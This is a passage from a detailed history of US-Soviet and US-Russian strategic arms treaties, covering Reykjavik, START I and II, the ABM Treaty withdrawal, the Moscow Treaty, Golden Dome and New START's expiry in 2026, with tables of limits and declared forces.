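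The two sides could not agree on sublimits within the 6,000-warhead limit, or on nuclear cruise missiles aboard ships. The American official Richard Perle pointed out that nuclear and conventional cruise missiles used the same launchers, so inspectors could not tell them apart from outside. Nitze suggested that each government simply declare its plans. Akhromeyev said that it made no sense to cut some weapons by half and deploy others without limit. The final treaty left these missiles out, and each government separately declared that it would deploy no more than 880.

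### One word

The last session took place on Sunday afternoon. Both governments kept detailed notes, and Savranskaya and Blanton found no direct contradictions between the two sets. The table compares the last American text with the Soviet one, as recorded in the State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986).

| | American text | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
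| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic offensive arms |
| Leaving the ABM Treaty | Not for ten years | Not for ten years |
| Work on space defenses in that time | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits | No tests in space, research and testing only in laboratories |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defenses | The sides negotiate a solution |

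When Reagan read out the American text, Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out the word "laboratory" on purpose, and Reagan said they had. Gorbachev then asked why the text covered only ballistic missiles in the second five years. It would have eliminated the weapons the Soviet Union relied on most while leaving bombers and cruise missiles, in which the United States was stronger. Reagan said he had misunderstood what the Soviets wanted and would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

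Gorbachev then returned to defenses and insisted on the word "laboratory". Neither man gave way for the rest of the meeting. Reagan said he had promised Americans that he would not give up SDI and that his supporters would attack him if he did. Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he scrapped Soviet missiles while the United States tested weapons in space.

Reagan complained that Gorbachev was rejecting a historic agreement over one word, but that word would have settled their dispute about the ABM Treaty. Both leaders promised to obey the treaty but disagreed about what it allowed. Under the narrow reading, the United States already could not test space-based weapons in the field, so confining them to laboratories would have taken away little. Under Reagan's reading, "permitted by the ABM Treaty" allowed tests in space.

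Reagan offered to share the finished defense and argued that it could threaten nobody once the missiles were gone. The Soviets did not believe him. Akhromeyev had told Nitze the night before that the United States would not even share civilian technology. His colleague Georgy Arbatov said the American plan required "an exceptional degree of trust".

According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Gorbachev said near the end of the meeting that he would sign in two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space, but Reagan refused. The American notes end with Gorbachev sending his regards to Nancy Reagan. The Soviet version also has Reagan telling Gorbachev, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway."

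### How close they came

On 30 October the Politburo discussed a softer position that would allow tests on the ground and in the air, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's terms. This seems too strong, since the position still banned tests in space, which Reagan had refused to accept in the last minutes of the summit.

Reagan would also have had trouble carrying out an agreement. His directive of 3 November kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out what he and Shultz had said about abolishing all nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs warned that even giving up the missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. Nobody at Reykjavik had worked out how to verify that a country had no nuclear weapons left.

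The results of the night session lasted longer. On 22 October the State Department sent its negotiators in Geneva new instructions based on the offers made at Reykjavik (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, 1986). NTI traces the treaty's two main limits to Reykjavik, along with the decision to set a lower cap on ballistic missile warheads. Negotiators fixed that cap at 4,900 in December 1987.

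### Why Moscow stopped insisting on defenses

By 1989 the Soviet Union had little reason to keep holding up START over SDI, which was still a distant prospect. Soviet scientists had told Gorbachev that missile defenses probably would not work, and that if they did, extra warheads and decoys could overcome them cheaply. Congress had cut SDI's budget and was still enforcing the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union also needed better relations with the West and lower military spending.

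In September 1989 Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union would sign START without a separate agreement on missile defenses. But in June 1991 the Soviet government declared that it could leave START if the United States broke or abandoned the ABM Treaty.

The limit on warheads made one of the scientists' remedies harder, because the Soviet Union could not add warheads indefinitely and stay in the treaty. It could still add decoys, which START's counting rules excluded as long as a missile released them by a different procedure from the one it used for warheads.

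### What the treaty limited

According to the State Department's *START Treaty*, the main limits applied in full seven years after the treaty took effect, with two interim deadlines.

| | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Counted warheads | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Of these, on ballistic missiles | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |

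Of the final 4,900 warheads, each side could have up to 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ones. Only the Soviet Union had heavy ICBMs, and the treaty cut them from 308 to 154. In a side letter, the Soviet government promised to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years, according to PNND's *START I Treaty*. Neither side could build a new type of heavy missile.

The treaty also limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles to 3,600 metric tons. The Soviet total in 1990 was about 6,600 tons and the American total about 2,400, so only the Soviet Union had to cut. Akhromeyev had wanted to promise this reduction in a Soviet statement, but the Americans insisted on a treaty limit that bound both sides (State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*).

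### How 8,500 warheads could count as 6,000

The treaty counted each type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, listed in an annex. The rules for bombers were more generous. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead. An American bomber with such missiles counted as ten but could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to 16. These discounts applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

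Suppose the United States had 4,900 warheads on missiles, 100 bombers with 16 bombs each and 100 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each.

| | Counted warheads | Weapons carried |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 100 bombers with 16 bombs | 100 | 1,600 |
| 100 bombers with 20 cruise missiles | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 8,500 |

This force would comply with the treaty even though its actual number of weapons exceeded the ceiling by more than 40 percent. The rules mostly helped the United States. At Reykjavik, Akhromeyev had said that the Soviet Union planned to have far fewer than 350 bombers and wanted more missile warheads in return.

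One argument for treating bombers more leniently was that they are poor weapons for a surprise attack on silos, because they take hours to arrive and air defenses might shoot some of them down. Akhromeyev answered that cruise missiles with a range of 2,500 kilometers could be fired from outside those defenses and were no less dangerous than ballistic missiles. His objection applies much less to bombers that carry only bombs, and the treaty gave those the larger discount.

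The rules for new missiles were meant to stop a country from testing a large missile with one warhead and adding more later. A new type with one warhead had to count as carrying at least the number of warheads that would fit in 40 percent of its throw-weight, based on the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it. If the missile could lift 2,000 kilograms and that warhead weighed 150 kilograms, the missile counted as carrying at least five warheads.

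Each side could also lower the number of warheads counted on its existing missiles by removing up to 1,250 warheads in total. To make it harder to put warheads back, a country that removed more than two from a missile had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. For Minuteman III, this rule applied even if only one warhead was removed. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads themselves.

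### Inspections, data and telemetry

START let each side look inside the other's strategic missiles for the first time. Up to ten times a year, each side's inspectors could visit a missile base, choose a missile and check that it carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. The treaty also provided for eleven other kinds of inspection or exhibition, and for permanent monitoring of plants that made mobile ICBMs. The INF Treaty had already introduced such monitoring at Votkinsk.

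Inspectors worked from a shared list in which each government declared the number and location of its missiles, launchers and bombers, including those not deployed, and supplied site diagrams (Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*). The governments updated the figures every six months and reported changes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A weapon found in an undeclared place would therefore be evidence of a violation, even if the other side could not count the whole force.

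Mobile missiles needed extra rules because they could move between satellite photographs. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in areas of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to display selected mobile launchers or bombers. The other side had twelve hours to bring them into the open, and also had to open the roofs of the road-mobile launchers' shelters. Every mobile missile carried a unique identifying mark.

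The treaty also settled the argument over telemetry that SALT II had left open. The country testing a missile still chose what to measure, but it had to broadcast all the measurements without encryption or jamming and give the other side recordings and the information needed to interpret them. American analysts therefore no longer depended on listening posts like those they had lost in Iran. Up to eleven tests a year could be exempt, but no more than four of these could involve any one missile type that had flown with a MIRV bus.

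### The withdrawals of 1991

Hard-line Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev three weeks after he signed START. The coup failed, but American officials worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. START did not cover these smaller weapons, which included artillery shells, short-range missiles and some naval weapons, and negotiating a treaty on them could have taken years.

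On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, except in a crisis, and take its bombers off alert. He asked Gorbachev to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, and added that the Soviet Union would reduce its strategic warheads to 5,000 instead of 6,000. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, renewed and extended the promises in January 1992.

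These withdrawals removed more weapons in a few months than negotiators could have hoped to, but without inspections or data exchanges. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock of shorter-range weapons ranged from about 12,000 to more than 21,000, so nobody abroad could say exactly how many Russia had destroyed. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, but they had no legal grounds to charge a violation because neither government had signed anything.

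### The Lisbon Protocol

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, before either country had ratified START. Its strategic weapons were now in Russia and three other countries. Ukraine had 176 ICBMs as well as heavy bombers, with about 1,900 warheads in all. Kazakhstan had 104 SS-18s, and Belarus had mobile SS-25s. Officers in Moscow still controlled the launch systems.

On 23 May 1992, the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus signed a protocol in Lisbon that made all five parties to START. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Russia refused to bring START into force until they had done so.

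Ukraine took the longest. Its parliament wanted security guarantees and payment for the uranium in the warheads, and in November 1993 it approved START with conditions that would have let Ukraine keep most of its weapons for the time being. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send all the warheads to Russia in return for nuclear fuel and other help. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December, when Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in Budapest promising to respect its borders. START entered into force the same day. The last warheads left Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. Russia broke the Budapest promise when it seized Crimea in 2014.

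### The forces of 1990 and 2001

Reductions had started before the treaty took effect, and Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to speed them up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. All parties met the final deadline of 5 December 2001. The table gives the totals declared under START's counting rules. By 2001 Russia held all the remaining Soviet weapons.

| | United States, 1990 | United States, 2001 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Russia, 2001 |
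|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 2,246 | 1,238 | 2,500 | 1,136 |
| Counted warheads | 10,563 | 5,949 | 10,271 | 5,518 |

The United States cut its counted warheads by 44 percent, and Russia cut its by 46 percent. Both countries ended far below the limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers, but the United States was only 51 warheads below the limit of 6,000. The warhead limit is therefore more likely to have constrained American planners than the limit on missiles and bombers, although the end of the Cold War had also given both governments reasons to cut.

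## START II, the end of the ABM Treaty and the Moscow Treaty

President George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in Moscow on 3 January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned MIRVed ICBMs, but it never took effect. Russia made its approval depend on the survival of the ABM Treaty, and President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from that treaty on 13 June 2002. Three weeks earlier, he and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty, a much looser agreement than START II.

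### Why the MIRV ban fell harder on Russia

The ban covered the missiles that were most useful in a first strike and most exposed to one. It did not cover MIRVed submarine missiles, on which each side could keep up to 1,750 warheads. The United States had most of its missile warheads on submarines. Russia relied on large MIRVed ICBMs, according to the Congressional Research Service report *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*.

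The rules for removing warheads added to the imbalance. A country could generally take no more than four off each missile. Most American MIRVed ICBMs carried three, so removing two left one, which the treaty allowed. Most Russian ones carried ten, and removing four left six, so Russia would have had to destroy those missiles. An exception let it keep 105 of the smaller SS-19s with one warhead each. The United States could also store the warheads it removed, and two Russian critics estimated in 1998 that it could keep 2,000 ready to put back.

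Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defense committee, said in 1996 that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach START II's limit. He put the cost at $40–50 billion, including silos. Without them, Russian forces could shrink to about 1,500 warheads. Some deputies preferred to put three warheads on each new SS-27 ICBM, which the treaty would have prohibited.

Yeltsin's officials replied that most of the old missiles would wear out by 2007 anyway, and that only a treaty would reduce American forces too. The US Congress strengthened the second argument by barring cuts below START I levels until START II took effect. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, warned that if Russia did not ratify, "we will become a second-rate nuclear power". Many Russian supporters agreed that the treaty favored the United States, but hoped to correct the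 imbalance in a START III.

### Delay in both legislatures

The Senate delayed its vote on START II in 1995, partly because of a dispute over reorganizing the State Department, and approved the treaty in January 1996. In Helsinki in March 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin tried to meet the Duma's objections. They agreed to move the deadline for reductions from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007, and to set a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads in START III so that Russia would need fewer new missiles.

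That September their governments also signed agreements on missile defense. The United States wanted defenses against shorter-range missiles to protect its troops abroad. The ABM Treaty allowed these but did not define how they differed from strategic defenses. The 1997 agreements defined the difference mainly by speed and range. A system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometers per second was legal if its owner tested it only against targets no faster than 5 kilometers per second, with ranges up to 3,500 kilometers. An ICBM warhead travels at about 7 kilometers per second. The same limits on test targets applied to systems with faster interceptors, but the two sides did not agree on whether all of these systems were legal. A separate memorandum made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan the Soviet Union's successors in the ABM Treaty.

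Few deputies took much interest in START II. When the defense and foreign ministers briefed the Duma in June 1998, organizers expected more than 150 members and fewer than 50 came. The Duma planned to debate the treaty that December but delayed after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. It rescheduled the debate for 2 April 1999, then canceled it after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo in March. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO earlier that month. Rokhlin had warned that short-range nuclear weapons in such countries could hit strategic targets in Russia.

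Iraq and Kosovo had no direct connection with the treaty's terms. But American pressure for ratification convinced many deputies that they could use the treaty as leverage in other disputes (Woolf and Goldman, 2001, *Arms Control After START II*).

Putin's allies won control of the Duma in December 1999, and it approved START II on 14 April 2000. Under the ratification law, the treaty could not take effect until the United States approved the 1997 agreements, and an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could justify Russia leaving START II.

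Clinton had not sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, where many members opposed the ABM Treaty itself. Senator Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, promised that any modified ABM Treaty Clinton negotiated would be "dead on arrival". START II was therefore already stalled when George W. Bush took office in January 2001.

### The American case for leaving the ABM Treaty

In August 1998 North Korea launched a rocket over Japan. Clinton then planned a missile defense site in Alaska and asked Russia to amend the ABM Treaty to allow it. Russia refused, and in September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the treaty on 13 December 2001.

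Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz made the case for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty in an article reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002). He argued that North Korea and Iran were seeking long-range missiles, and that the treaty stood in the way of ship- and aircraft-based defenses and of joint work with allies. He also argued that the United States and Russia should stop basing their relations on the ability to destroy each other, and that withdrawal would not cause an arms race with Russia.

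Neither North Korea nor Iran had an ICBM in 2002, and the new interceptors still needed years of testing. Bush also cited the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the hijackers had used airliners, not missiles. In November 2001 Burr cited reports that the two governments were close to a deal giving the Pentagon more freedom to test while keeping the treaty in force. Such a deal would only have postponed the choice between deployment and the treaty, because the Pentagon wanted interceptors in Alaska that it could use in an emergency.

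Russian officials doubted that the American missile defense system would stay small. They had heard members of Congress call for much larger defenses, and Russia's forces were shrinking. Woolf and Goldman add that Moscow may have feared that China would build up its nuclear forces in response to even a limited American defense. North Korea tested an ICBM in 2017, so the American forecast of a threat was right, though amending the treaty might have been enough to address it.

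### Russia renounces START II

Putin called the US decision to leave the ABM Treaty a mistake in December 2001 but said it did not threaten Russia's security. When the withdrawal took effect, Dmitry Rogozin, head of the Duma's foreign affairs committee, called it a "big political mistake", while another official told reporters there was "no need for retaliation" against a defense that did not yet exist, according to Bellona (2002).

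On 14 June the Russian foreign ministry declared that Russia was no longer bound by START II and accused the United States of refusing to ratify it, though the Senate had approved the original text, but not the extension or the missile defense agreements. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, judged the announcement more symbolic than substantive because the treaty was unlikely to take effect anyway. According to STAR Site, a Russian arms control website, the Duma said the new Moscow Treaty helped limit the damage from the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

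### The Moscow Treaty

In November 2001 Bush announced that the United States would reduce its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, whatever Russia did. Putin wanted a binding agreement. *Negotiating Stability* (Cortino 2025), which draws on interviews with people involved in the negotiations, describes the resulting treaty as something of a "consolation prize" for Russia after the loss of the ABM Treaty.

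The Moscow Treaty, signed on 24 May 2002, has five short articles. It required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. It set no limits for earlier years, so a country could legally have stayed above 2,200 until 30 December, met the limit for one day and exceeded it again on 1 January 2013. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice.

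The Moscow Treaty did not define a deployed warhead. The United States counted warheads on missiles in their launchers or at bomber bases, but excluded those on submarines in overhaul and a few spares. It could meet the limit by moving warheads into storage and could later redeploy them. Russia suggested that it would meet the limit mostly by eliminating missiles, launchers and bombers, although the treaty did not require either side to destroy anything.

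The Moscow Treaty had no inspections. The two governments planned to rely on START I for verification, but under START I's counting rules, warheads that the United States had removed from a missile could still count. START I was also due to expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. According to Cortino, the two sides kept discussing verification after the signing but could not agree. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in 2011.

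### Did withdrawal destroy the regime?

Limits on offensive weapons outlasted the ABM Treaty by more than twenty years. START I inspections continued until 2009, and the two countries signed New START in 2010. The clearest loss was the MIRV ban. Around 2010 Russia began deploying the Yars, a MIRVed relative of the SS-27, much as some Duma deputies had proposed in 1998. The deadlock over ratification had probably doomed the ban already, but the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty removed Russia's remaining reason to accept it.

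A stronger accusation is that the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty drove Russia to build new weapons. Putin presented four of them on 1 March 2018 as an answer to American missile defenses, and Cortino also says the withdrawal played a key role in Russia's development of new hypersonic weapons. The histories of these weapons only partly support the accusation.

| Weapon | What it does | Origin | Later progress |
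|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | Glides and maneuvers toward its target after release from an ICBM | Soviet research of the 1980s, in response to SDI | Flight test in 2004; in service December 2019 |
| Sarmat | Heavy ICBM to replace the SS-18 | Development from about 2011 | First full flight test in April 2022 |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile with very long range | Russian accounts say after December 2001 | Reported flight of 14,000 km in October 2025 |
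| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo for attacking coasts | Soviet designs for giant nuclear torpedoes in the 1950s; current project public since 2015 | Reported test under nuclear power in October 2025 |

Work on Avangard began while the ABM Treaty was in force, so the US withdrawal cannot have started the program, though it may explain why Russia kept funding it. Russia had another reason to build Sarmat, because its SS-18s were old and the factory that had made them was in Ukraine. Deputies were already discussing a Russian plant for large missiles in 1998. However, START II would have prohibited Sarmat.

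Burevestnik and Poseidon fit Putin's explanation better. Both avoid the high, predictable path where American interceptors are designed to hit warheads, and Russia would have little obvious reason to want either if it trusted its ordinary missiles to get through. But no internal Russian records like Kataev's are available for these decisions, and the dates do not show how much weight officials gave to missile defense, prestige or the interests of weapons designers.

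### 44 interceptors and 1,500 warheads

The United States put its first interceptors in Alaskan silos in 2004. Since 2017 it has had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against ICBMs. Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, in its last public declaration under New START. If each interceptor destroyed one warhead, the American system would stop fewer than 3 percent of them.

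Russian planners worry more about having fewer warheads against a larger defense. In 1998 Yuri Maslyukov, a former Communist member of the Duma, said that Russia might have only 300 warheads by 2010, and that even a limited defense could then cast doubt on its ability to retaliate. His forecast was far too low, but an American first strike might also leave Russia with a few hundred. The table assumes that the defender fires two interceptors at each warhead and always destroys it. The force of 400 interceptors is hypothetical.

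| Russian warheads fired | Stopped by 44 interceptors | Stopped by 400 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,549 | 22 (1%) | 200 (13%) |
| 300 | 22 (7%) | 200 (67%) |

Real interceptors sometimes miss, and decoys would lower these figures further. Russia's retaliatory force is safe at present numbers. Russia's argument that American defenses could grow is more reasonable, because a country can take a decade or more to replace its missiles and has to guess what defenses they will face. In November 2020 an American ship shot down an ICBM-range target with an SM-3, an interceptor the Navy had bought mainly to stop shorter-range missiles. Russia therefore could not be sure that the 44 interceptors in silos were the only ones that could stop its ICBMs.

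Missile defense also makes deep cuts harder. As Woolf and Goldman noted in 2001, a given defense matters more as offensive forces shrink, so American defenses mattered more to Russia because it wanted a START III limit of 1,500 warheads or fewer.

### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered a defense of the whole United States against missile attacks by any country, including Russia and China. The plan, soon renamed Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. Article V of the ABM Treaty would have prohibited these interceptors.

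Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are out of range when a missile takes off. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that engaging ten ICBMs launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites, or 780 per missile (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). The whole system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The space layer would account for about 60 percent of that, or roughly $70 billion for each of the ten missiles. Launching twenty missiles together from the same region would roughly double the number of satellites needed. McNamara's argument that offense is cheaper than defense is much stronger here than against the ground-based defenses of 1967.

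Cheaper rockets have made large constellations possible, and Starlink, a commercial internet network, already has more than 10,000 satellites. But Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that space-based interceptors would fall out of orbit and need regular replacement. They also judge that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*, CBO also concluded that Golden Dome could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

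The program's director, General Michael Guetlein, puts its cost at $185 billion and says outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of the design. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he described a narrower first goal in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would link existing systems to stop attacks by smaller states or a surprise strike on American leaders. Newer technologies would follow by 2035. Twelve companies have passed early ground tests for the space interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

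Congress has not settled how to pay for Golden Dome. It provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but in November 2026 Senate appropriators rejected the administration's plan to seek another $17.1 billion through a one-time budget bill, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). They instead offered $9.4 billion in regular funds and asked for an independent cost estimate. The 2025 order gives Russian officials good grounds to say that the United States did not keep to the "limited" defense Bush promised in 2002, but so far the larger defense exists mostly as plans and contracts.

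## New START and its expiry in 2026

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. Inspections stopped in March 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Since then, neither government has announced an increase in deployed warheads or begun talks on new limits.

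### Replacing START I

START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009, and its inspections would end with it. In July 2009 Obama and Medvedev agreed that a new treaty would set each side's limits somewhere between 1,500 and 1,675 for warheads and between 500 and 1,100 for missiles and bombers. The second range was wide because the United States had many more missiles and bombers than Russia and did not want to scrap them.

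Delegations led by Rose Gottemoeller and Anatoly Antonov had been meeting since May. They continued their talks in Geneva from September but missed the December deadline. According to *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026), the White House had proposed a short political pledge to stay within START I's limits in the meantime. Moscow refused, partly because foreign inspectors could be admitted only under a ratified treaty.

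The two sides also argued about telemetry, because Russia was testing new missiles and the United States was not. They agreed that each would share data from at most five launches a year. According to the US Department of Defense, they also added a third limit during the talks that included launchers and bombers not in service, which made it harder to keep a reserve for a sudden build-up. The US Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011.

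### What the treaty limited and what it left out

Each side had seven years to meet the limits. The table shows the totals they declared early in the treaty's life and in their last exchange.

| | Limit from February 2018 | US, March 2012 | Russia, March 2012 | US, September 2022 | Russia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 812 | 494 | 659 | 540 |
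| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,737 | 1,492 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 800 | 1,040 | 881 | 800 | 759 |

In 2012 Russia was already below two of the three limits, so the United States had to make most of the cuts. Each side could choose its own mix of weapons within the totals, since the treaty had no separate limits on heavy or mobile ICBMs and did not ban MIRVs. The United States chose to put only one warhead on each of its ICBMs, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* (2026) reports that the treaty required this. The Air Force finished removing the extra warheads from its Minuteman missiles in June 2014, while Russia kept several on many of its own.

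New START counted the warheads actually on board each missile. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Bombers carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so counting their real load would have given zero. But the 43 American bombers of September 2022 counted as only 43 warheads, while the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that up to 800 weapons are available for them.

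The treaty did not limit stored warheads or shorter-range weapons. The United States had 3,748 warheads in its stockpile in September 2023, more than twice the limit on deployed ones. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, of which 2,600 were for strategic forces. That leaves about 2,000 for shorter-range weapons, of which the United States has far fewer. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates that the Russian total is closer to 4,400.

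The treaty also did not cover some of Russia's new weapons. The Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile did not fit any of its three categories. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) lists hypersonic weapons among those not covered, but this is only partly right. The Avangard hypersonic glider counted because it rides on an ICBM, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019.

### Counting the warheads on one missile

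Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Before inspecting a Russian ICBM base, for example, the United States had to give at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but the team named the base only after it landed. The base then had to stop moving its missiles.

When the inspectors arrive, Russian officers tell them how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carries. The inspectors then pick one missile to check. The Russians may cover the warheads to hide their shape, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes that each must have its own cover, so the inspectors can still count them. If the Russians say that a covered object is not a warhead, the inspectors can test it with a radiation detector.

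Under New START, if officers declared four warheads on a missile and inspectors found five, the declaration was false. START I inspections were less precise because they checked a missile only against the number of warheads attributed to its type.

If one missile in five carried an undeclared warhead, an inspection of one missile would have a 20 percent chance of finding one. Ten such inspections at missile bases, with missiles chosen at random, would have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10). If only one missile in fifty carried an undeclared warhead, ten inspections would have an 18 percent chance. The inspections could therefore expose large-scale cheating within a year or so but might easily miss a few extra warheads, which would have had little military value.

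By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications of movements, launches and other changes. Nearly all the inspections took place in the nine years before the pandemic, when the treaty allowed 324, so both governments used almost their full quota. New START replaced permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory with a requirement that Russia report within 48 hours when a missile left the factory.

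### Extension and suspension

In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to bring China into the negotiations. China refused, and that June American officials opened talks with Russia in Vienna beside empty places marked with Chinese flags. In the autumn the administration stopped insisting that China take part and offered a short extension of New START if Russia froze its whole nuclear stockpile, including shorter-range weapons, and accepted new verification. Russia was willing to declare a freeze for a year but would not accept the verification. President Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and agreed with Putin on a five-year extension, the only one the treaty allowed, two days before it would have lapsed.

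Both countries had halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. By the time the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine and was under Western sanctions. In August, Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, arguing that the sanctions prevented its own inspectors from traveling on equal terms. In November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in noncompliance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*.

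Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and he wanted British and French weapons included in future talks. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data.

Without inspections, the United States could no longer confirm how many warheads Russian missiles carried. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but said in its report for 2024 that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of the year. Russia's last declared warhead total was one below the limit, so loading a single missile differently could have put Russia over.

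### Expiry without an answer

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea. In January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", and said he would get a better agreement. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Russian foreign ministry had still received no formal reply on 4 February, the day before the treaty ended.

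The news site Axios reported on 5 February that American and Russian officials in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months while they negotiated. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussion, but no American official did, and neither president announced an agreement. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

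American officials set out much broader aims. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in Geneva on 6 February that future agreements should take account of all Russian nuclear weapons and of China's growing stockpile. He called Russia's lead in shorter-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". He also said the United States had stored warheads it could deploy if the president ordered it.

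### The gaps in the record

Just Security calls it historically inaccurate to describe the expiry as the end of half a century of binding limits, and the treaty dates support this. Many accounts nevertheless described it that way. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, wrote that strategic weapons were without a treaty-bound cap for the first time since 1972.

| Period | Binding agreement on strategic offensive weapons |
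|---|---|
| October 1972 – October 1977 | Interim Agreement |
| October 1977 – December 1994 | None, because SALT II never took effect |
| December 1994 – December 2009 | START I |
| December 2009 – February 2011 | Only the Moscow Treaty, whose limit applied to a single day in 2012 |
| February 2011 – February 2026 | New START |

The Interim Agreement, START I and New START were in force for 35 of these 53 years. Their ceilings applied for only about 25, because the first deadline for meeting them came three years after START I took effect and seven years after New START did.

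A weaker version of the claim is correct, because at least one treaty on strategic arms was in force at all times from 1972 until 2026. The ABM Treaty covered the long gap before START I. During that gap the two governments also kept negotiating and, until 1986, mostly observed the SALT limits. In 2026 they were not negotiating and had only Russia's conditional promise.

### Room for more warheads

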